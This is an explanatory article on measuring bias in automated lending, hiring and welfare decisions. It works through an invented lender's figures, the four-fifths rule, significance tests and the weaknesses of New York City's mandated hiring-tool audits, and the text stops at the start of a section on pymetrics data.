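# Detecting bias in automated decisions from data: how to measure disparities and what the measurements cannot settle

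## What decision records can show about bias

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or shapes decisions that an official then signs. These systems may follow written rules or use a model fitted to past cases. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of definitions from research on fair machine learning, lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among their uses.

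A bias audit checks whether an automated decision system treats groups of people differently. It usually uses the organisation's own records of who applied, what the system decided and what happened afterwards. Calculating the differences between groups is mostly counting and division. Interpreting them is much harder, because a prejudiced rule and an even-handed one can produce very similar numbers.

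### From inputs to a decision

Many of these systems first use a model to turn what the organisation knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, into a score. In lending, the score usually estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The system then compares the score with a threshold, or cut-off. A lender with a cut-off of *c* approves everyone whose score is at least *c* and refuses everyone else.

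The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, starts with the case where both kinds are equally bad, so the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is best, and its cut-off is one half. For lenders, the two kinds are rarely equally bad. Suppose a default loses a lender four times what a repaid loan earns. If we count the earnings from a repaid loan as 1, a loan with repayment probability *p* earns *p* × 1 and loses (1 − *p*) × 4 on average, so it is profitable on average only if *p* is above 0.8. Someone at the bank has to choose that cut-off, and a bank with different costs or aims would choose a different one.

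Decision records contain one row per case. A loan applicant's row might include their income, debts and payment history, a score of 0.84, the decision "approved" and, two years later, the outcome "repaid". Some files also record the applicant's sex or ethnicity, but many do not. A refused applicant's row ends at the decision, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid a loan the bank never made. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

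The last entry in the row, the recorded outcome, stands in for the target, which is what the system is meant to predict. The two can differ. A court may want to predict crime, but its file records re-arrests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if members of one group are more likely to be re-arrested after the same offence, that group will look more criminal in the data.

A file may also cover only part of the process. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook, notes that automated systems rarely operate without any human judgement, and that hiring involves sourcing, screening, interviewing, selection and evaluation. Records from the screening software can show no disparity between groups even when the interviews produce one.

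### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is wrong. Discrimination is a disparity that someone judges wrongful under a stated legal or moral standard. The law mainly concerns protected groups, whose members share a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the United States, these traits include race, sex, religion and disability.

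Arithmetic can establish a disparity but not the standard for judging whether it is fair. *Testing discrimination in practice* states that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing a test does not certify a system as fair.

American law has worked with two standards. Disparate treatment means treating similar cases differently because of the group they belong to, as a lender does openly if it requires a score of 0.80 from one group and 0.85 from another. Disparate impact means that a rule applied to everyone falls harder on one group without adequate justification. A lender with a single cut-off of 0.80 may refuse far more applicants from one group than from another, and under this standard it would have to show, roughly, that the business needs the rule. In British and Australian law the corresponding terms are direct and indirect discrimination.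 Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini also use these terms in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*.

Deleting the group field from the data resolves neither worry, because other fields act as proxies, which are recorded traits that carry information about an unrecorded one. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such weak clues, which together can identify it fairly accurately. A model trained without the group field can therefore compute nearly the same function as a model trained with it.

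Which disparities are unlawful also depends on current law, which changed a good deal in the United States in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, amended its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with effect from 21 July (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The old rules had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, an advocacy group that opposes the change. Under the new text, the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes this text and reports that two advocacy groups and two companies sued over the rule on 27 May. The Education Department made a similar change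 in July, so a school policy that falls harder on one group of students will now count as discrimination only if the school intended it (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The change in credit rules does not alter a lender's data. But a gap in approvals that could have supported a disparate impact claim under the old rules no longer supports a claim under the new ones unless someone can show that different treatment lies behind it. The same gap may still be unlawful under other statutes or in other countries, and people may still consider it wrong on moral grounds.

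### An invented lender

A fictional lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. Because the figures are invented, the tables also show whether the refused applicants would have repaid a loan, which is information that no real audit has.

| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Refused | 110 | 140 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

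| Group B | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Refused | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Auditors summarise such tables with a few rates. Here approval is the positive decision and repayment is the positive outcome, so a true positive is an approved applicant who repays and a false positive is an approved applicant who does not.

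| Rate | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 750/1,000 = 75% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Base rate | would repay ÷ all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Precision | approved and repay ÷ approved | 690/750 = 92% | 460/500 = 92% |
| True positive rate | approved and repay ÷ would repay | 690/800 = 86% | 460/600 = 77% |
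| False positive rate | approved and do not repay ÷ would not repay | 60/200 = 30% | 40/400 = 10% |

Precision and the true positive rate have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repaid, while the true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approved. Mitchell and colleagues connect the choice of denominator to whose position one takes. To a loan officer, who knows only the decision, the groups look identical, since 92% of approved loans are repaid in each. To applicants who would repay, the groups look different, because the lender refuses 140 of the 600 in group B (23%) and 110 of the 800 in group A (14%).

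Overall accuracy reveals almost none of this. The lender decides correctly for 83% of group A (690 approved who repay plus 140 refused who would not) and 82% of group B.

The word "positive" can mislead readers who come to lending from criminal justice. In Mitchell and colleagues' court example, the positive decision is detention and the positive outcome is re-arrest, so a false positive is someone the court detains who would not have been re-arrested. The nearest equivalent in lending is a false negative, an applicant who is refused but would have repaid. Approval can also harm borrowers, since a loan they cannot repay may damage their credit score. Group A has 60 such borrowers and group B has 40.

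A real auditor of this lender would see only the total in each group's "Refused" row, 250 and 500, and not how many of those applicants would have repaid. The auditor could still calculate the selection rate and precision, but the other three rates require that missing count. An auditor who assumed that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved borrowers would estimate a base rate of 92% in both groups and miss the 20-point difference between them.

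Even the full tables do not show the cause of the disparity. They contain no scores, so they cannot show whether the lender used the same cut-off for both groups. And if group B really does repay less often, some of the causes may be unjust, even though the lender did not create them.

### Where the practice comes from

Auditors can compare selection rates using the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that calls for scrutiny when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* recounts. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office,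 OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has submitted a proposal to rescind them for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Psychometricians had worked on a related problem since the 1960s, checking whether educational tests predicted later performance fairly. Economists approached it through motive. In 1957 Gary Becker described prejudice as costly to the decision-maker, since an employer averse to one group loses money by turning down good candidates. By the same reasoning, if a lender holds group B to a higher standard, approved B applicants should default less often than approved A applicants. Comparing how favourable decisions turn out in each group is called an outcome test. The invented lender's figures show no difference,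 with 92% of approved borrowers repaying in both groups. The test has a known flaw, because the average approved borrower can differ in risk between groups even when the cut-off is the same.

Another approach, the benchmark test, compares decision rates after adjusting for relevant differences between applicants, usually by regression. Ruggieri and colleagues cite studies that used economic and statistical methods to document unfair treatment in mortgage lending, hiring, wages and racial profiling.

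All of this work began with a suspicion about a particular group in a particular setting. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, instead used a computer to search a database for discriminatory patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Their longer paper, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, explains why a search is necessary. A bank may appear to approve men and women evenly overall while older women find it extremely difficult to get car loans, and a large file contains a huge number of such combinations of group and circumstance. The software extracts rules from the records and measures how much worse the result becomes when group membership is added to a rule. If 25% of people in New York are in the bad credit class but 75% of black people in New York are, the ratio is 3. The analyst sets the ratio at which a rule counts as discriminatory,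 so here as well a person makes the legal or moral judgement.

The same paper shows how to detect redlining, the refusal of credit by district, in files with no field for race. Suppose 95% of people from one neighbourhood are in the bad class, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. Of every 100 people there, 5 are outside the bad class. Even if all 5 are black, 75 of the 80 black residents are in it, which is 94%, or about 3.7 times the rate for the whole city. The calculation assumes that the people in the bank's file resemble the people in the census, but applicants for credit often differ from their neighbours.

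Audits reached a wide public in the following decade, when outsiders began to test systems already in use. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces today's auditing practice to two of them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records requests to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of re-offending, and reported bias against black defendants. The developer disputed this by pointing to a different rate. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial facial analysis products and found that performance varied with gender and skin colour, with the most errors on darker-skinned women. They needed no decision records, because anyone with suitable photographs could check the products' answers. Auditors of loan or bail decisions cannot check answers this way, so they depend on the records the organisation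 kept.

### The order of work

An auditor of the invented lender would first get the 2,000 rows and each applicant's group, or a way to estimate it. Comparing the groups would show approval rates of 75% and 50%. The auditor would then investigate the cause, looking for signs that the lender held group B to a higher standard and for differences between the applicants that bear on repayment. Next, the auditor would decide how to handle the 750 refused applicants, who have no repayment outcomes, and whether a "missed payment" in the file is a fair measure of failure to repay. Auditors who find a problem at this stage often have to return to the comparison, because a faulty outcome field makes every rate that relies on it unreliable. Finally, to judge the result, someone would have to name the standard under which a gap of 25 percentage points would be wrong.

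## Getting records that can answer the question

The auditor of the invented lender had 2,000 complete rows. Real auditors usually have less, because the organisation under audit often decides what to hand over. Missing data can hide a disparity or make one appear where none exists.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs at least a table of totals for each group. With totals, like those in the invented lender's tables, the auditor can calculate selection rates but cannot tell what caused them. To compare A and B applicants who have similar incomes and debts, the auditor needs a row for each applicant. Totals also fix the groups in advance. An auditor who receives only separate figures for women and for people over 60 cannot work out the figure for women over 60.

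The file has to include everyone the lender considered. A selection rate can't be calculated from approved loans alone. People who drop out before the system records them are harder to notice. Suppose an online eligibility form had turned away another 250 people from group B before they could apply. B's selection rate would then be 500 out of 1,250, or 40%, but the file would still show 50%.

If the file contains scores instead of decisions, the auditor also needs the cut-off to work out who got a loan.

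Dates and version numbers matter because organisations replace their models. Suppose the lender replaced its model halfway through the year, with 500 applicants from each group before the change and 500 after it. The old model approved 375 from A and 200 from B, and the new one approved 375 and 300. The totals are still 750 and 500, which gives an impact ratio (B's selection rate divided by A's) of 0.67 for the whole year. But the old model's ratio was 0.53, and the new one's is 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

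Finally, the auditor needs to know what people did with the system's output. In another variation, the software recommends 750 applicants from A and 600 from B, and loan officers then turn down 100 of the recommended B applicants. An auditor who had only the software's recommendations would calculate a ratio of 0.80 and miss that the officers' rejections lowered it to 0.67. One who had only the final decisions might blame the software for the whole gap.

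### Routes to the data

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, distinguish three levels of access for outside auditors.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group | Calculate and compare rates | Adjusting for differences between applicants |
| Rows with the system's outputs, or rows and a way to query the system | Calculate rates for any recorded subgroup and look for causes | The model's inner workings |
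| Rows without outputs, plus knowledge of the type of model | Train a copy of the model and audit the copy | The decisions people actually received |

Totals can still be used as legal evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud detection algorithm for childcare allowances using only totals, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

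The level of access an auditor gets depends largely on how they seek it. Public records requests, like ProPublica's for the COMPAS data, apply only to public bodies, and officials can refuse them. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud system. The British government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a judicial review and never released further information about it.

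Courts and regulators can compel disclosure. Researchers obtained individual records on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's risk assessment tool through court orders. Data protection authorities may have similar legal powers, but they often lack the resources for a statistical audit and choose other kinds of investigation. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, so they cannot use it to get records from a bank or a welfare office.

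Under a research agreement or an audit contract, the organisation can set the terms. It has a reason to cooperate mainly when it expects a good result, so the audits that take place show better results than a representative sample would. Even a client paying for an audit may be unable to supply the data. Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in New York, describes employers who wanted an audit but depended on a software vendor for the data. Some vendors resisted, and in some cases non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer blocked access.

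An auditor can also send applications to the live system and record its decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives a rule for when such an auditor can stop. For example, a regulator might tolerate a gap in approval rates of up to 20 percentage points. After each decision, the auditor finds two pairs of approval rates, the best fit to the results among pairs that exceed the limit and the best fit among pairs that respect it. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the first pair's likelihood to the second's. The auditor concludes that there is a violation if the statistic crosses an upper boundary, or compliance if it crosses a lower one, and otherwise stops when the queries run out.

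Suppose the auditor sends the invented lender 100 profiles from each group, and the system approves 75 from one group and 50 from the other. This 25-point gap is only weak evidence of a breach. The best-fitting pair of underlying approval rates that breaks the limit makes these results only 1.3 times as likely as the best-fitting pair that respects it. If the auditor sent 1,000 profiles from each group and the system approved the same percentages, the results would be about 17 times as likely. In Pitsiorlas and colleagues' experiments, audits of systems with gaps close to the limit often ended without a verdict within a realistic number of queries. Seeing scores as well as decisions sometimes shortened the audit considerably, but it helped little in these close cases.

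Approval rates measured through queries depend on which profiles the auditor sends, and these may not resemble the real applicants. Queries also cannot show what a loan officer does after the system responds.

### How much poor access distorts the result

Zaccour and colleagues simulated how flaws in an auditor's records change the measured gap between racial groups. They trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of each data set for a simulated auditor and calculated the gap from these complete records. Then they degraded the records in one way at a time and recalculated the gap.

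Sample size mattered most when the true gap was small. In the parole data, the model labelled black people as likely reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white people. More than 10% of samples with 1,000 records showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples with 500 records. An auditor with one of those samples would have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people.

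An organisation can safely delete a column such as income from the file if it keeps the model's original predictions. But if an auditor has to run the model on the incomplete rows, the predictions change, and losing even one important column could mislead the auditor. Where the true disparity was large, missing columns made it look smaller. Auditors often do not know the full list of inputs, so they may not realise that any are missing.

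The privacy results are the most useful for deciding what to ask for. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to the totals, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. It has a setting, ε, and a smaller ε means more noise. With more than 5,000 people, the totals remained reliable at an ε of 0.05, which is strong protection. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5.

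Another way is to generate synthetic data, which are artificial rows that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. All four generators tested in the simulations understated any disparity that existed, and one, PrivBayes, made every model look fair. An organisation worried about privacy should therefore release noisy totals rather than synthetic data, although totals have the limits described above.

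Auditing a copy of the model worked about as well as auditing the original with the same number of test records, but it required many more records overall because most were used to train the copy. All these results are probably optimistic, because the simulated auditor always knew each person's group and true outcome and never faced two faults at once.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits of software that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

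The audit is narrow. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio compares selection rates if the tool selects candidates, and scoring rates if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

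Using the median avoids the need to know the employer's cut-off, but it can give a very different impact ratio from the one at that cut-off. Suppose we apply the New York rules to the invented lender's scores, and 540 of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants belong to group A and 460 to group B. The scoring rates are then 54% and 46%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. But the lender approves 1,250 people, and at its actual cut-off the ratio is 0.67.

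For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

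Three quarters of the reports used records of real candidates. The law lets auditors pool such records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses. Since employers set their own cut-offs, pooled figures can hide a disparity at one employer.

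Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some of the auditors who did this generated the candidates' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't reflect how the tool treats people, and on average they are equal for every group, so an audit based on them will tend to clear any tool.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some candidates, and in several it was missing for far more candidates than it was recorded for. Many ratios reported as above 0.8 could be below it, depending on the missing values. Most audits also did not include the job (62%) or the date when the employer began using the tool (86%). Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the data.

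Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit covers many groups, and one low ratio, perhaps for a very small group, is enough to put it in the 53%, so the figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets had a low ratio. None of the low ratios came from the breakdowns by sex alone.

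### Audits that nobody can find

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). They found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but this cannot establish that those employers broke the law.

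The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and correctly reach different answers about whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

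Some bad results appear to go unpublished. Of 386 measurements in the published reports, only nine impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* reports that auditors said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Publishing a low ratio can give a rejected candidate evidence for a lawsuit, while the maximum fine for a violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish. Gerchick and colleagues' 53% doesn't contradict the nine in 386, because it counts audits with any low ratio, in a larger and later collection. We can't learn much from either figure about tools whose audits nobody published.

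The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. Its commissioner told the City Council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and had received few complaints and no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective in a report published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, which may help explain the lack of complaints. The department found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff checked the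 same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in *Auditing the Audits* and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, so the main weakness remains.

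That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Other states have not copied the compulsory audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices to candidates, though courts may consider an employer's own bias testing as evidence.

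### How a firm can pass without being fair

The simplest way to improve the result is to choose which rows to include. If the invented lender classifies 167 of the 500 refused applicants from group B as "incomplete" and leaves them out, B's selection rate rises to 500 out of 833, or 60%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Every remaining row is genuine, so an auditor who checks them will find nothing wrong. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that with a client's data "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so.

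A firm can also try several time periods, model versions or ways of defining the groups and report the one with the best figures. Researchers call this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with scientists who try many analyses until one is statistically significant. Or it can approach several auditors and hire the most lenient, which is known as opinion shopping. Figures can also be distorted without any plan to mislead, as when one client with no data on gender assumed that half its candidates were women.

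A lender can also cheat in an audit by query if it can recognise the auditor's applications, because it can then use a more lenient model or a lower cut-off for them. It might recognise them by the account they come through, or because 200 arrive in an hour. The auditor can make this harder by applying through the same website as ordinary customers. The auditor can also resubmit applications that the lender has already decided. If the new answers differ from the recorded ones although the lender says the model has not changed, the auditor may not be testing the system used for customers.

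Gerchick and colleagues propose ten reforms, several of which would make manipulation harder. Employers would register each audit with the regulator before using the tool, and a public archive would keep the old versions. Auditors would report the tool's version number, the dates of the data and how they collected and filtered it, and would measure disparities across the whole range of scores instead of only at the median. They could also run their own tests on the system through a controlled connection, without seeing the vendor's code. The researchers also mention licensing auditors and rewarding people who uncover bias as further possibilities.

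An archive would show that an employer had replaced a bad report with a better one, but not that it had removed 167 rows before the auditor arrived. To prevent that, the auditor would need to extract the data, or at least compare the number of rows with a count the employer cannot easily change, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

### Reading a published audit

A reader with only the published report can still learn a good deal by asking these questions.

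- **Whose decisions are these?** If the report pools several employers and gives no separate figures, it says little about any one of them.
- **Are the records real?** Test data needs a convincing explanation of where it came from. Random scores are worthless, and synthetic rows probably understate any gap.
- **How many people applied, and how many are in the table?** The report should explain the difference, including any small groups it omits.
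- **How many people have no recorded race or sex?** If they outnumber the rest, the ratios could be far from the truth.
- **What counts as success?** A share above the median score is not the share the employer would interview or hire.
- **Which version, and when?** An audit of last year's model may not apply to the one in use now.
- **What happens after the software?** Good ratios at the screening stage do not rule out a gap at the interview.
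- **Does the arithmetic work?** Divide the number selected by the number of applicants and compare the result with the stated rate, since some New York reports failed this test. A ratio above 1 means that the auditor did not use the most selected group for comparison, as 54% of the New York audits did not in at least one case.
- **Who picked the data, and who decided that the tool "passed"?** Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so a green tick on a New York audit is the opinion of the auditor or the vendor.

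## Comparing decision rates between groups

An auditor who has the lender's records and knows each applicant's group can start by dividing group B's approval rate by group A's. The lender approves 50% of group B and 75% of group A, so this impact ratio is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the lender would have had to approve 600 people from group B instead of 500.

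The ratio depends on which decision the auditor counts. This lender refuses 25% of group A and 50% of group B, so it refuses B twice as often. When nearly everyone receives the favourable decision, the ratio can be close to 1 even if one group receives the unfavourable decision far more often. Suppose a welfare office investigates 2% of one group for fraud and 6% of another. The favourable decision is not to investigate, which the office makes for 98% and 94%, so the impact ratio is 0.96 although the second group is investigated at three times the rate. When favourable decisions are rare, the ratio can be low although the gap in percentage points is small. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.5, but the gap is one percentage point. An auditor should therefore publish the rates alongside the ratio.

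### Could the gap be chance?

The records establish that the lender approved 250 fewer people from group B. A significance test calculates how often batches of this size would show a gap at least this wide if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval.

The usual tool is the pooled two-sample z-test. The auditor first calculates the approval rate for everyone together, which is 1,250/2,000, or 0.625. If that rate applied to both groups, the gap between them would still vary a little from one batch of applicants to the next. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

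√(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0217

Dividing the observed gap of 0.25 by 0.0217 gives a z of about 11.5. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. Chance alone produces a z that large about 5% of the time, but it would almost never produce one of 11.5.

Because z grows with the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap, a small gap can produce a large z. Two variations on the lender example show this.

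| Lender | Approved from A | Approved from B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented lender | 750 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 11.5 |
| A very small lender | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| A very large lender | 51,000 of 100,000 | 50,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The small lender has the same approval rates as the invented one, but with 20 applicants in each group, luck could easily account for the difference. The large lender's gap is almost certainly real but probably too small for anyone to act on. For this reason, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidance and reports adverse impact, the American term for a disparity that calls for scrutiny, only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

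An auditor who always requires both conditions will miss gaps that affect many people but leave the ratio above 0.8. If the very large lender approved 75% of group A and 64% of group B, the ratio would be 0.85 and the lender would pass, although group B would receive 11,000 fewer approvals than group A. The 1978 guidelines behind the four-fifths rule allow regulators to pursue a smaller gap like this if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

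A 95% confidence interval shows both the size of a disparity and the uncertainty in the estimate. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the invented lender's ratio, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.72, entirely below 0.8. For the very small lender, it runs from 0.40 to 1.11, which includes both a severe disparity and a slight advantage for group B.

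### Small groups and many tests

A disparity may affect only people with a particular combination of traits, such as older women from one ethnic group. To find it, the auditor has to compare combinations, and every added trait leaves fewer people in each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. The lender's 2,000 applicants would average 50 per combination, and some combinations would contain only a handful.

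When a subgroup of 30 people is compared with the 1,000 applicants in group A, one loan can decide whether the auditor reports adverse impact. If the lender approves 17, the ratio is 0.76 and z is 2.3, so the auditor reports it. If the lender approves 18, the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the auditor reports nothing. Even if the subgroup's true chance of approval were only 50%, there would be an 18% chance that the lender would approve 18 or more and the auditor would miss the problem.

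Even when the test detects a disparity, the estimate of its size is imprecise. With 15 approvals out of 30, the ratio is again 0.67, but its confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.96. An audit of 30 people can therefore detect a severe disparity but often cannot distinguish it from a mild one, and finding no disparity is only weak evidence that none exists.

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of disparities that can't be detected in a group because of its size. Ferrara reports that fixed thresholds often flag noise in small intersectional groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes a test that adapts to group size. It uses a Wald test for large groups, which, like the z-test, divides an estimate by its standard error. For small groups it uses Bayesian inference,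 which yields a range of plausible values without relying on large-sample approximations. Thirty rows provide little information whatever the method, but an auditor can state, beside every "no disparity found", the smallest disparity that the data could have revealed.

The four-fifths rule can also produce false alarms, because it compares every group with the one that has the highest approval rate. If five groups of 100 applicants all have the same 50% chance of approval, the highest rate will typically be about 56% and the lowest about 44% by luck alone. That gives an impact ratio of 0.79, low enough to prompt scrutiny under the rule even though no group was treated differently. Here z would typically be about 1.6, so the significance test would usually prevent the false alarm.

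An auditor who runs 40 tests at the 5% level should expect about two significant results even if the lender treats all 40 groups identically. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by setting a stricter limit on p-values, based on how many tests the auditor ran and how strong the results are. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as wide as the observed one if the groups had equal chances.

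Suppose an auditor tests ten jobs and six have p-values below 0.05: 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.040. The auditor sorts all ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005 (0.05 × 1/10), the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015, the fourth with 0.020 and so on. The first four are below their limits. The fifth and sixth exceed their limits of 0.025 and 0.030, and the other four exceed 0.05, the highest limit. The auditor therefore reports four jobs instead of six. With these limits, the correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to 5% or less.

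How strictly to correct the results depends on how they will be used. A regulator choosing which employers to investigate can tolerate false alarms, since the investigation will expose them. Bommasani and colleagues note that uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement. A newspaper about to name an employer has more reason to apply a statistical correction.

### How pooling misleads

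Both the ratio and the z-test assume that the auditor has combined the right decisions. For example, an employer might have two jobs, each of which attracts 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 150 of 500 (30%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.50 |
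| Both jobs | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is 1, but in each job one group is half as likely to be selected as the other. If Job 1 is in the warehouse and Job 2 is in the finance department, the employer is sorting people by group, and the pooled ratio does not show it.

Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose the employer selects 60% of applicants for Job 1 and 30% for Job 2, whatever their group, but 800 of A's 1,000 applicants apply for Job 1 and 800 of B's 1,000 apply for Job 2. The employer selects 540 people from A and 360 from B, a ratio of 0.67, even though the two groups have equal selection rates within each job. An auditor would want to know why the groups applied where they did. If recruiters had steered group B towards Job 2, the separate figures for each job would be misleading because they would hide the effect of that steering.

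Splitting the data too finely also hides disparities. If the first employer divided its records among 50 offices, each office would have ten applicants from each group for each job. An office that selected three from A and six from B for Job 1 would have a z of only 1.3, so even if all 50 offices had this same gap, it would not be significant in any of them. Auditors can avoid this by calculating the gap within each office and then combining the evidence, as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does. This works when the gaps favor the same group, but combining the two jobs in the table this way would make their gaps cancel out again.

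### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in real records from pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, the company could not edit or veto the research.

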